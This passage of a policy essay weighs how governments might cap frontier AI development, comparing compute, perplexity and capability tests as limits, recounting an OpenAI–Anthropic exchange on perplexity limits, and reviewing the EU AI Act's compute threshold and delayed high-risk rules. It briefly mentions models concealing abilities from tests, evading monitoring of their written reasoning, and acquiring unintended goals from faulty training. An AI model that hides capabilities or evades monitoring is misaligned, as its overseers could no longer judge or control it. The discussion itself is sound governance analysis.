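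A government that adopts both a ceiling and a deadline should therefore decide beforehand which takes priority. If research goes badly, the government can't keep to both, and as the deadline approaches, developers will press it to raise the ceiling. The ceiling also protects less than it seems to, because thirty months at the maximum permitted risk would add up to a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. The policy does much better only because the risk stays far below the ceiling for most of that time.

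### What should a limit measure?

Nobody can observe the monthly risk of catastrophe directly, so a limit has to use a proxy. One option is training compute, which officials can estimate before training starts from the number of chips and how long they will run. Its main weakness is that better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a dangerous model.

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that takes better algorithms into account (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model still is about the next token. A perplexity of 2 means that it is about as unsure as someone guessing a coin toss. Developers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the pretraining loss, which is about 0.69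 for a perplexity of 2. A lower loss means better prediction, whether it comes from more chips or better methods.

In a passage quoted in Davidmanheim (2026), *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, though he does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a limit and on what they must achieve before crossing it. One possible milestone is a successor to the current method of monitoring models, which relies on reading the reasoning they write out before answering. Developers would then set the next limit. This rule is adaptive because progress in safety determines when the limit moves.

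A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could loosen as confidence in safety techniques grows and as people become more capable, according to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026).

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but gave three reasons why it would make a poor limit by itself. The first is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets feedback. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but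 scored 127 and 149 for capability. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so a tightening limit would have stopped the weaker model first.

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. His third is that a limit on the first stage of training would push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to give models unintended goals. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

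OpenAI's record makes the first objection seem the most serious. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed most of the company's progress up to late 2025. The loss has fallen quickly since then, so a limit adopted now would probably restrict more.

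Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same underlying perplexity, capability rose 52 percent as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (95 percent interval: 35 to 75 percent). If the same holds for closed models, the limit would at most halve the speed of progress. The slowdown would probably be smaller, because developers would put more effort into the other stages of training once they could no longer make progress in the first.

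Comparing models from different companies is also difficult. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose one model divides a passage into 100 tokens with an average loss of 0.7, and another divides it into 130 with an average loss of 0.54. Both predict the passage equally well, since the total loss is about 70 in each case, but a limit of 0.6 per token would stop only the second. Dividing the total by the number of characters would fix this, provided everyone used the same text and no model had seen it in training.

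| Measure | When an inspector could check it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before and during training | Better algorithms |
| Perplexity | During training, with the developer's help | Gains from reinforcement learning |
| Capability tests | Mostly after training | Abilities nobody tested for, or that the model concealed |
| How much the model speeds up AI research | Once the developer uses it | Dangers unrelated to research |

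Kaplan would still track loss, along with a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) also think a limit on perplexity would be good, though less good than other ways of slowing down, and would include it among several measures.

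One way to combine them is to use the early measures to decide which models need close examination, and the later ones to decide whether development may continue. Errors in choosing which models to examine are then easier to correct. If the compute threshold is too low, a harmless model goes through unnecessary tests. If it is too high, perplexity or a later test may still reveal the problem, though possibly only after the dangerous model exists.

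### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021, was an attempt to write a correctable law for a fast-changing technology. The draft sorted AI systems mainly by intended use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and set requirements for others it classed as high-risk, including selecting job applicants and deciding who gets credit.

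The draft AI Act would have let the Commission add high-risk uses without a new law, but only within eight areas already listed, such as education and policing. The model behind ChatGPT, which appeared in November 2022, had no single intended use, so the Commission could not have dealt with it by adding another item to the list. Lawmakers can make a rule adjustable only in the ways they foresee, which is Collingridge's information problem again.

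The EU could still change its AI Act because the law had not yet passed. Parliament and the member states added separate duties for general-purpose models, over objections from France, Germany and Italy, which had preferred codes of conduct, and reached agreement in December 2023. If they had adopted the original draft in 2022, they would have needed to amend it almost at once. The slow process gave them time to learn, but lawmakers can't count on having that time when a danger is urgent.

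The final Act is easier to adapt to surprises. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk", so its developer must test it for dangers, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. It can also designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as those above it, which would allow it to cover a strong model trained with less computation, such as DeepSeek-V3.2.

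These powers have a mild sunset clause. They last five years from August 2024 and renew automatically unless Parliament or the member states object. The Commission must also review the list of high-risk uses every year and, starting in 2029, the whole Act every four years.

A mistake in setting the threshold also does little harm, because developers may still train models of any size and only take on extra duties if they cross it. If the same threshold were used to limit development, it would have to be set much more carefully, because a mistake could stop useful research altogether.

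The Act came into force in August 2024 and was to apply in stages. The bans took effect in February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models in August 2025, though the Commission could not fine those models' developers until August 2026. Most of the rules for high-risk uses were also due in August 2026. But the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and several governments had not yet chosen the authorities to enforce the rules. Companies were also lobbying for a delay.

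In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules until the standards were ready, but no later than a set date. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates, and in May 2026 they agreed on December 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery and medical devices. In the same amendment, they added a ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent. So at the end of 2026, the Act's bans and its duties for general-purpose models apply, but its rules on recruitment, credit and other high-risk uses do not yet apply.

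Supporters of early regulation can say that this is how a correctable law should work. When legislators found that companies could not reasonably comply on time, they postponed the deadline without repealing the rules. They also tightened the law where a new harm had appeared. Forcing companies to meet requirements that nobody had yet explained would have been expensive and probably protected few people.

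The delay is harder to defend as a response to evidence about danger, because nobody had shown that automated recruitment or credit decisions were safer than legislators had thought in 2023. The EU delayed the rules because the institutions that had to apply them were not ready, and it could do so again in 2027 for the same reason. Companies that had prepared on time gained nothing over those that had waited, which may encourage more companies to wait next time. The Commission's original proposal was closer to an adaptive rule, since it tied the start to an event, the publication of standards. But anyone who wanted a longer delay would then have had a reason to hold up the standards.

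The postponement seems to show weak preparation more than good design, but it does limited damage because courts and later rules can still address the harm from most of these uses. A delay would matter far more for a limit meant to take effect before a dangerous model exists. The duties for general-purpose models, which come closest to such a limit, kept their original dates. A better test of the Act's adaptability will be whether the Commission uses its power to move the compute threshold, or to designate models below it, before a model trained with little compute causes serious harm.
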